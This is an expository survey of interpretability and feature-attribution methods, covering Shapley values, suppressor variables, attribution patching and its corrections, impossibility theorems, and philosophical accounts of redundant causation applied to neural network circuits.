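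When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output on every real input. Their conditional scores are identical, but the interventional score is nonzero only for x₁ in f and only for x₂ in g. Someone who cares only about predictions on real data has no reason to distinguish the two models, but someone who wants to know which parts a model depends on does. Interventional scores and ablation can both produce unrealistic inputs, since they combine a replacement value with other values that may never occur alongside it. Conditional scores avoid these combinations, but they can't distinguish f from g, because the two models differ only when x₁ and x₂ have different values.

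Chen and colleagues reply to both sides that the choice depends on the question. They illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. This is expected from the formula for linear models, because the interventional score measures how far such a replacement moves the output.

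In the second experiment, the researchers tried to identify the genes behind a drug response. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped. Assigning importance to those genes would be an error if the goal were to find which genes the model uses.

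Scores for features a model doesn't use may still be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. Body mass index still received a conditional score because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could reveal when a model uses proxies for a sensitive feature that its designers left out, but they recommend being true to the model for most applications of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

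### Credit for upstream causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) deliberately modifies integrated gradients so that a feature can receive credit for its effects on other features, even if the model doesn't use it directly. The method requires a causal graph of which features influence which. It fits a second model to predict each feature from its causes, then uses the chain rule to divide the credit between the feature's own variation and the variation that comes from its causes.

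In the running example, suppose that x₂ causes x₁, with x₁ = 0.9x₂ plus a remainder. The model is still f = x₁, and the input is x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a baseline of 0. Of the change of 1 in x₁, 0.9 comes from x₂ and 0.1 from the remainder. Causal integrated gradients therefore gives 0.9 to x₂, which the model never uses, and 0.1 to x₁. At a share of 90 percent, E is 1, which matches the causal sparsity of the model, but the one feature in the explanation is x₂ instead of x₁. If x₁ caused x₂ instead, the same model and input would give scores of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

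Scores that reflect the data are useful for finding causes outside the model. Michiels and colleagues trained a network to recognise blood cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal. Their method ranked the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) that respond to the signal well above other genes. Its enrichment score was two to three times those of integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. Those two standard methods were better at ranking the genes whose own activity had changed. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as true to the data and not meant for debugging a model. Errors in the graph it uses can also affect its results. Performance declined when they removed or reversed edges, though it barely changed when they added false ones.

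### Dropping a feature and refitting the model

Leave-one-covariate-out importance can produce the opposite error, a score near zero for a feature that a model uses heavily. It measures how much the expected squared error rises when a researcher drops one input feature, or covariate, and refits the model on the rest. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) derive a simple formula for the linear case.

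Suppose that the target is y = βx₁ + γx₂ plus noise, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Without x₁, the best a refitted model can do is replace it with its predicted value, ρx₂. The coefficient of x₂ therefore rises from γ to γ + βρ. What the new model cannot recover is β(x₁ − ρx₂), and the average square of this quantity is

β²(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 the importance of x₁ is 0.19β². For an exact copy it is 0, however large β is.

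If an experimenter instead sets x₁ to its average of 0 in the original model without refitting, the squared error rises by β² on average, whatever the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, this is more than five times the increase after refitting. The increase is larger because the coefficient on x₂ stays as trained, whereas refitting adjusts it to compensate for the loss of x₁.

Leave-one-covariate-out measures whether a feature adds information about the target beyond what the other features provide. In Raskutti and colleagues' example of two identical features, it gives each an importance of 0, although the trained model depends on both. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a zero for an exact copy technically correct, because dropping the copy does not reduce accuracy, but they warn that a user could easily take it to mean that the regression does not depend on the feature.

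Shapley values computed from refitted models don't solve this problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a target that depends on only one of d identical features. Leave-one-covariate-out gives that feature a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives it β²/d, which is also close to 0 when d is large. The unused copies get the same score as the feature the target depends on.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also examine ways to correct for correlation. One is to divide the importance by 1 − ρ², which turns 0.19β² back into β² in the linear example. When one feature is an exact copy of the other, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Another is to calculate what the importance would have been if x₁ had been independent of the other features. This requires estimating the target for combinations of features that rarely occur, so there is little data to estimate from. They call the correction a "Faustian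 bargain" and recommend the simpler division.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can be essential to a model's accuracy without being related to the target at all. Suppose that y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that n is standard normal noise independent of y. A model receives two features:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

The function f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. The sign of x₁ alone matches y 84 percent of the time, and x₂ alone predicts y no better than chance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature.

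The trained model depends on x₂. Setting x₂ to its average of 0 leaves only y + n, and accuracy falls from 100 to 84 percent. Replacing x₂ with its value from another input lowers accuracy to 76 percent, because the replacement adds more noise.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between the sexes even though the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the patient's measured level. A clinician who sees a high attribution score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

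Stefan Haufe and Rick Wilming's research group has studied which methods give credit to suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores for a two-feature problem much like the one above in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). The suppressor's score was nonzero for the gradient, integrated gradients, both kinds of Shapley value, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. It was also nonzero for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and for counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would alter the decision.

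A few methods did give the suppressor zero. One, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals y, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Another, FIRM, measures how much the expected output varies with the value of a feature. A Shapley value for a feature's share of explained variance also gave zero if the researchers kept the model fixed, but not if they refitted it for each set of features.

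The group's image benchmark gave similar results. The researchers generated 8 × 8 pixel images with information about the class in the left half and only noise in the right half. Some of that noise also appeared in the upper left corner. They trained linear classifiers and tested how well each method's scores separated pixels related to the class from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pattern and FIRM approached 1 when the signal was strong. LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. Some methods scored a corner that contained only noise higher than the corner that contained only signal.

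These rankings depend on the definition of a correct answer, which the benchmark defined as a statistical association with the class. Pattern measures association, so it does well on this test. It fails in the first example of this section because, with f = x₁ and ρ = 0.9, the unused x₂ has a covariance of 0.9 with the output. The table applies five measures to both examples. The suppressor columns use the input y = 1, n = −0.5, which gives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The last two rows are averages over the data, calculated with the target equal to the model's output and with a linear model wherever a model is refitted.

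| Measure | f = x₁: used x₁ | f = x₁: unused x₂ | f = x₁ − x₂: x₁ | f = x₁ − x₂: suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting the input to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the output (Pattern) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Only the interventional Shapley value matches the effect of ablation in every column. Pattern gives a high score to a feature that the model does not use and zero to one that the model depends on. In the suppressor example, its explanation has size 1, while N, K and D are all 2.

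### Does importance require association with the target?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the premise behind the benchmark. They argue that people told that a feature is important assume it is related to the target, and that the usual purposes of explanation depend on this assumption. For instance, a scientist looking for the causes of a disease gains nothing from a list of features that only correct for noise. They therefore require that a feature receive a non-zero score only if it is associated with the target.

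Their argument is strong for questions about the world. It also identifies a real risk of error in questions about fairness, because a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another feature. In the suppressor example, the model subtracts x₂ to remove n from the output, which would otherwise vary with n.

The premise fails for questions about the model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that removing or altering a suppressor inevitably reduces accuracy, and they treat this as a flaw in removal-based tests. But the loss of accuracy is a fact about the model, and an explanation that omits the suppressor cannot account for it. They also write that intervening on the suppressor in a similar example would not affect the model's output. That is true if the intervention changes the noise itself, because x₁ and x₂ then move together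 and the change cancels. If an experimenter changes only the input x₂, the output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Janzing and colleagues drew this distinction between a feature in the world and an input to the algorithm.

The premise can fail even for questions about the data. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and let y = x₁x₂. The two features together determine y, but neither is associated with it alone. Both would therefore count as unimportant under a rule that requires each important feature to be associated with the target on its own. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that, for this reason, scoring features one at a time is not enough.

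They propose a new Shapley value that uses causal knowledge, and illustrate it with a blood test. A patient's glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 fits either a healthy patient who ate 100 grams or a diabetic patient who ate nothing. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, so conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. This association is not evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. It appears only because the comparison is between patients with the same reading, which both breakfast and diabetes affect, an error known as collider bias.

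The new method removes this bias by observing the feature it scores and setting the others by intervention. Breakfast then scores 0, and the glucose reading gets the credit for the extra precision that comes from knowing about breakfast. In the example with y = x₁x₂, each feature still gets half of the credit. The method needs a causal graph of the data, and its scores describe how the features relate to the target, independently of any particular trained model. A model that used both measurements to diagnose diabetes would still need the breakfast entry, because without it the two patients with a reading of 125 would look the same.

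## Local and averaged scores: saturation, cancellation and the choice of baseline

Even a score that depends only on the model can mislead about the effect of ablation. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change around a component's current value, whereas an ablation moves the component to another value, and the output may respond quite differently in between. Averaged scores can also mislead because large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel. Both problems bear on the second premise, that a local or averaged score tracks the effect of a finite change.

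### Flat and curved functions

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable to show how a gradient can miss a cause entirely:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The function is saturated at x = 2, meaning that x has already had its full effect and a slightly different value would not change the output.

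Saturation can produce an explanation that is sparse and wrong. Suppose the model also has a second input with a small weight, so the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 0.1y, with x = 2 and y = 1. Gradient times input gives 0 to x and 0.1 to y, so y receives all of the attribution and E = 1. Setting y to 0 lowers the output by 0.1, while setting x to 0 lowers it by 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the causal counts N, K and D are also all 1, but they count x instead of y.

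A curved function can cause the opposite error. The function f = 10x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 2.5 at x = ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1. At x = 1, the gradient and gradient times input are both −10, although setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

Integrated gradients gets both cases right with a baseline of 0. In the first, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half, so it averages ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In the second, the gradient falls steadily from 10 to −10, so it averages 0 and the score is 0. With a single variable, the score always equals the effect of replacing x with the baseline, because completeness requires the only score to be f(x) − f(x′).

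With several variables, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 0. But setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting x₁ to 0 does. Both features are necessary, so N = 2, while E = 1. The results for x₂ differ because integrated gradients moves both features together, whereas the ablation moves x₂ alone.

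### The choice of baseline

Moving the baseline changes the score even when the model and input stay the same:

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 10x(1 − x) at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | −10 |
| Effect of setting x to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, another baseline | 0 (baseline 1.5) | −2.5 (baseline ½) |

A baseline of 1.5 lies on the flat part of the first function, so the score drops to 0. In the second function, the baseline of 0 happens to give the same output as the input, but any replacement other than 0 or 1 would have changed the output. Each score is the exact effect of one replacement, so a score of 0 is not evidence that x never matters.

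Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. Sarpong and Commey list averages and random samples, which are also used in ablation, as possible baselines, along with structured references such as a blurred copy of an image. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report.

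The same choice of baseline arises inside language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored neurons for their contribution to subject-verb agreement. In one set of runs, the baseline for each neuron was its activation on a matched sentence, with "The parent" in place of "The parents". In another set, the baseline was zero, which suits behaviours that have no matched sentence available. As in activation patching, the matched baseline gives no credit to a neuron that responds equally to both sentences, but the zero baseline can.

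### Effects that cancel

Suppose a component raises the logit for the correct answer by 1 on half of a set of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, although ablating it changes the output on every prompt. The average correctly measures the component's net contribution, but it cannot distinguish the component from one that has no effect on any prompt. Averaging the absolute values does distinguish them, since it gives 1 for this component and 0 for the other. Because the cancellation comes from the averaging, it affects exact ablation effects as well as gradient estimates.

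Effects can also cancel on a single input. A component early in a transformer influences the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that read from it. Say that patching it raises the output by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.9 through a later layer, for a total of 0.1. If a gradient overestimates the second route by just 3.4 percent, it puts that route at −2.9986 and the total at 0.0014, about seventy times too small. (Had the routes cancelled exactly, even an exact ablation would read zero.)

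### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Attribution patching, the gradient approximation to activation patching, is open to both saturation and cancellation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested it on pairs of prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save every component's activation, a.
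2. Run it on the second prompt and save the corresponding activations, a′.
3. Choose an output to explain, such as the log probability of "Spain" on the first prompt, and use one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to every saved activation.
4. For each component, multiply a′ − a by the gradient. If the activation is a vector, multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.

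The product estimates the effect of patching that component alone. Exact patching would take one forward pass per component, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

For the saturated function, the estimate is wrong in both directions. Patching x from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Patching x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the estimate is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2. The exact effects differ only in sign, while the estimates also differ in size because they use gradients from different runs.

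In a transformer, saturation often occurs in attention. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid of its match score, which is flat at both ends. Suppose the score is high enough to give a weight of 0.9997. Lowering the score by 8 cuts the weight to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated with true rankings in Pythia-12B and found that many of the components attribution patching had wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot.

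The improved method, AtP*, makes two corrections. One recomputes the attention weights exactly when queries or keys change, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would start from the true drop of 0.4997. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second correction, GradDrop, addresses cancellation between routes. It runs the backward pass once per layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example with effects of 3 and −2.9, blocking the later layer leaves an estimate of 3. In a model with 31 layers, the averaged score would rise from 0.0014 to about 0.1, which is large enough to notice.

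The evidence for the first correction is stronger. It accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in Pythia-12B. GradDrop recovered three neurons that the plain method had badly underrated, and Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the reason by comparing each neuron's direct effect with its total effect. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why it was underrated. GradDrop also helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

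Overestimates are easier to catch than underestimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-scoring components exactly, which reveals any whose scores are too high. This check misses components whose scores are wrongly low, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the effect that any one of them could have. The bound relies on the effects of several components roughly adding up, which is a form of the third premise.

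### Later corrections

The size of the error depends on how much the gradient changes between the old value and the new one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate this from the second derivative. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the corrected estimate is

gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For f = 10x(1 − x) at x = 1, patching x to 0 gives δ = −1. The first-order term is −10 × −1 = 10 and the second-order term is ½ × −20 = −10, so the corrected estimate is 0, which is exact because the function is quadratic. For the saturated function at x = 2, both derivatives are 0, so the correction changes nothing. In the attention example, the correction raises the predicted drop from 0.003 to 0.013, but the true drop is 0.5.

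Splitting the change into smaller steps and recomputing the derivatives at each step helps in such cases. Five equal steps from 2 to 0 start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The last two are on the slope, so the estimate becomes −0.8, close to the true −1.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". For factual recall, the researchers replaced one word of the prompt with a random token.

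| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The gains range from large to slight, and in Pythia-410M a single step made the estimates much worse because the changes in activation were too big for it. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect on the indirect-object task by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. The correction moved it up to 12th.

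A second-order term that is large relative to the first also suggests that an estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's recommended threshold flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. The correction's practical value is less clear because, by their count, one step takes two backward passes per head, while an exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass. A researcher might as well patch the flagged heads directly.

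Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network using a special rule for each type of operation. The rules treat the nonlinear part of each operation as a constant. For example, many MLP neurons compute x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. The neuron's output is lowest at x = −1.28, so the gradient there is 0, although replacing x with 0 would raise the output from −0.28 to 0. Holding σ(x) at its current value of 0.22 makes the coefficient 0.22, and multiplying this by the change in x, 1.28, gives the correct change in output, 0.28.

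Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same amount of compute. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. The rules also hold the attention weights constant, so they assign no credit through queries and keys. They would therefore miss the effect of a component that matters only because it changes where a head attends, which is the false negative that AtP* was meant to fix.

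Another objection to layer-wise relevance propagation, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to describe the function, but less serious if researchers can check the scores against exact patches in the network they are studying.

Arora and colleagues used relevance patching to rank neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping about 200 of the highest-scoring neurons and setting the rest to their averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Relevance patching needed one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten. The ablation test changes every neuron outside the chosen set at once, so it checks the ranking as a whole rather than the effect of each neuron.

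A simpler remedy is to measure some of the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a sample of components exactly and use the sample's median error to adjust the estimates for the others. This works because the errors on a prompt tend to have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when using the same computing time to patch only the top-scoring components exactly.

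Averaging over many prompts left much of each component's error in place, because the error tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a separate set of prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 percent.

### What complete and linear scores leave open

An accurate estimate of the effect of one replacement may still reveal little about the effects of other changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

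Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients and attribution patching are not complete, so the theorems do not apply to them.

The theorems also need a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a sufficiently rich class of models. For any pattern in which the output might respond as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, the class must include models that follow this pattern inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it as a few connected linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this requirement.

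Under these conditions, for any local pattern and any number, some model in the class has that pattern and has that number as the score for feature j. The score alone therefore cannot show whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Any rule that uses the scores to decide between two patterns has a worst-case true positive rate no higher than its worst-case false positive rate, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss.

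Functions with the same score can have different slopes at the input. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the function 10x(1 − x) has a score of 0 and a slope of −10. Its negative, −10x(1 − x), also has a score of 0, but its slope is 10. A constant function has a score and slope of 0. Subtracting c × ReLU(1 − 2x) from the first function changes its score to any chosen value c. This term is 0 wherever x is at least ½, so it leaves the function unchanged near the input. At the baseline it lowers the output by c, which raises the score by the same amount. The same construction works in a model with more features if the output depends only on this one, because linearity reduces the problem to a single variable and completeness then determines the score.

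Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that trained models behave better than these worst-case results suggest. First, they prove that for a family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to its average, but a user would have had no way to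 know this in advance.

The theorems concern movements near the current value, so they count less against claims about the effect of replacing a feature with the baseline. A complete score gives exactly that effect when there is only one variable, but it may not when several variables interact, as in the min(x₁, x₂) example.

### Added assumptions and direct queries

One way to avoid this result is to know more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions the model could otherwise make on a random sample of inputs. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, even if the slope has a known limit, because the function can bend sharply near the input. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Similarly,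 SHAP is informative about decision trees only if their depth is limited.

The slope of 10x(1 − x) changes by 20 for each unit of x. Someone who knew that the slope could change no faster than this, and saw a slope of −10 at x = 1, could conclude that it stays negative for at least 10/20 = ½ a unit on either side. On the left, the slope changes sign at x = ½. The guarantee does not extend beyond that point, so it does not cover the effect of setting x to 0. Being informative in Günther and colleagues' sense is a weak requirement, since ruling out predictions in a tiny region is enough.

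Limits of this kind are hard to establish for a large network. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the second derivatives changed by sampling three points between the old and new activations. The resulting error bound held for 82 percent of the component-prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Such estimates make a score more trustworthy but do not guarantee its accuracy.

Another escape is to question the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues sample n values of the feature within a distance δ, run the model on each, and check whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of size ε with probability of at least

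1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, ten runs give a probability of 99.4 percent. Complete and linear scores still fail under the same limit on the slope, so the advantage comes from running the model at the values in question. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90 percent of the time.

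## Necessity, sufficiency and redundant causes

Ablating one component and rerunning the model gives the exact effect of that change. The third premise is that these single-component effects also show what happens when several components change together. The main difficulty, well known to philosophers of causation, is that an event can have several causes without depending on any one of them.

### Two rocks and a bottle

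Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. If both rocks strike at the same moment, and either would have shattered the bottle alone, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, this is preemption.

The simple counterfactual test counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. A single ablation applies much the same test to a component of a model. When both rocks strike together, neither throw counts as a cause, because the other rock would still have shattered the bottle. Suzy's throw also fails the test in the preemption case, because Billy's rock was on its way. That result is hard to accept, since her rock broke the bottle.

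Attribution scores don't distinguish the two cases either. If we record only who throws and whether the bottle shatters, both cases are the function max(a, b) at a = b = 1. As before, N = 0, K = 1 and D = 2, and each throw has a Shapley value of ½. In the preemption case, Billy therefore gets half the credit even though his rock never touched the bottle. No method that only removes throws and checks the bottle can tell the cases apart, because they differ only in what happens between the throws and the shattering.

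Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, write those events as equations for the preemption case:

- Suzy's hit = Suzy's throw
- Billy's hit = Billy's throw and not Suzy's hit
- Shattering = Suzy's hit or Billy's hit

They use such equations to compare definitions of an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The dominant definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In its modified 2015 version, X is an actual cause of Y if both occurred and changing X would have changed Y while some set of other variables kept their actual values. X must also have no unnecessary parts.

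To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle shattering, we hold Billy's hit at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw. Neither rock then hits the bottle, so it stays intact, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because when we remove it, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whichever variables we hold at their actual values. In a neural network, we would run the same test by freezing a backup component at its normal activation while ablating the main one.

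When both rocks strike together, the modified definition counts only the pair of throws as a cause. If we remove Suzy's throw while holding Billy's at its actual value, Billy still throws and the outcome is the same. Earlier versions allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, so under them we can remove Billy's throw first, and each throw then counts as a cause.

Schaffer (2003) argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each throw is a cause by itself. Knowing that Suzy threw is enough to predict and explain the shattering, and a court would not excuse her because Billy threw too. An unbroken physical process also runs from her throw to the bottle, and many philosophers rely on such a process to explain why she is the cause in the preemption case. If neither rock did anything individually, it would also be a mystery how the two together could break a bottle.

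The philosopher Hugh Mellor objected that a cause must make its effect more likely, and Billy's rock already makes the shattering certain, so the other rock cannot make it more likely. Schaffer replied that preemption refutes this requirement. A weak thrower who throws first may break the bottle even though, by stopping a strong thrower from throwing, they lowered the chance that it would break.

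Schaffer's argument from processes carries over to neural networks better than the argument from blame, because a researcher can trace a component's activation through the weights to the output. But nearly every active component has some path to the output, so if having a path were enough to make a component a cause, almost all active components would be causes. Schaffer addresses a similar problem with trivial influences, such as the sound of a dog barking near a murder, by requiring that a cause be essential to the process.

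| Test | Both rocks strike together | Suzy's rock strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual test | Neither throw is a cause | Neither throw is a cause |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Schaffer | Each throw is a cause | Suzy's throw only |
| Halpern and Pearl, modified | Only the pair is a cause | Suzy's throw only |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Each throw is a cause | Suzy's throw only |

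Lee and Bareinboim propose their own definition of a cause because Halpern and Pearl's also counts switches as causes. For example, a switch might send current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. If we hold the unused circuit at "off" and flip the switch, the lamp goes out, so the switch counts as a cause of the light. They consider this wrong because the lamp would have been on with the switch in either position. Their definition lets an experimenter hold fixed only variables that changing the candidate cause doesn't affect. Flipping the switch affects both circuits, so neither can be held fixed.

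They also show that the distinction depends on how much detail the model includes. If the model leaves out the hits and takes Billy's throw as given, the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, just as the lamp lights with the switch in either position. Any definition that rejects the switch as a cause must then also reject Suzy's throw. For a neural network, the amount of detail depends on the choice of units, so the third premise cannot be tested entirely separately from the fourth.

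### Redundant components in neural networks

Mueller argues that interpretability research has inherited the weaknesses of the counterfactual test. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either alone can bring it close to its maximum activation. Ablating one barely lowers the third neuron's activation, so a search that tests components one at a time discards both. Yet the two neurons may respond to different inputs, such as geographical terms and political terms, while both activate a neuron that promotes country names. They will look interchangeable as long as every test prompt contains both kinds of term.

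Mueller suggests finding backups by ablating the components already known to matter and then searching again. This works only if the first search finds the main component. In the rock example it doesn't, because Billy's rock fully compensates for the loss of Suzy's. Backup attention heads in language models usually compensate only partly, so the first search can still find the main head.

For overdetermination, he recommends both ablating a component where it is active and activating it where it is inactive. If nobody has thrown, adding either throw shatters the bottle, so the second test identifies both throws as causes.

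Mueller answers two objections. Some researchers may accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable. He replies that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the findings. Others may object that the puzzles arise only if causation is all or nothing, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. He replies that redundancy can still make a graded effect misleadingly small, and that researchers often treat graded effects as all or nothing anyway by keeping only components whose effects exceed a threshold.

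The practical importance of this is less clear. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that when several components support the same output, their effects generally add up, so each has a measurable effect. He cited the success of pruning, which removes parts of a model with little loss of performance, as evidence that redundancy is common. But pruning would also succeed if the removed parts had contributed nothing.

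### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller's second argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. If C depends on B and B depends on A, C may still not depend on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have lived anyway.

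The example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, fits in two equations:

ducking = boulder

survival = 1 − boulder × (1 − ducking)

When the boulder is 1, ducking and survival are both 1. Setting ducking to 0 lowers survival to 0. Setting the boulder to 0 also sets ducking to 0, but survival stays at 1. An experimenter who measures only survival will therefore keep ducking and discard the boulder, and the resulting circuit will omit the cause of the ducking.

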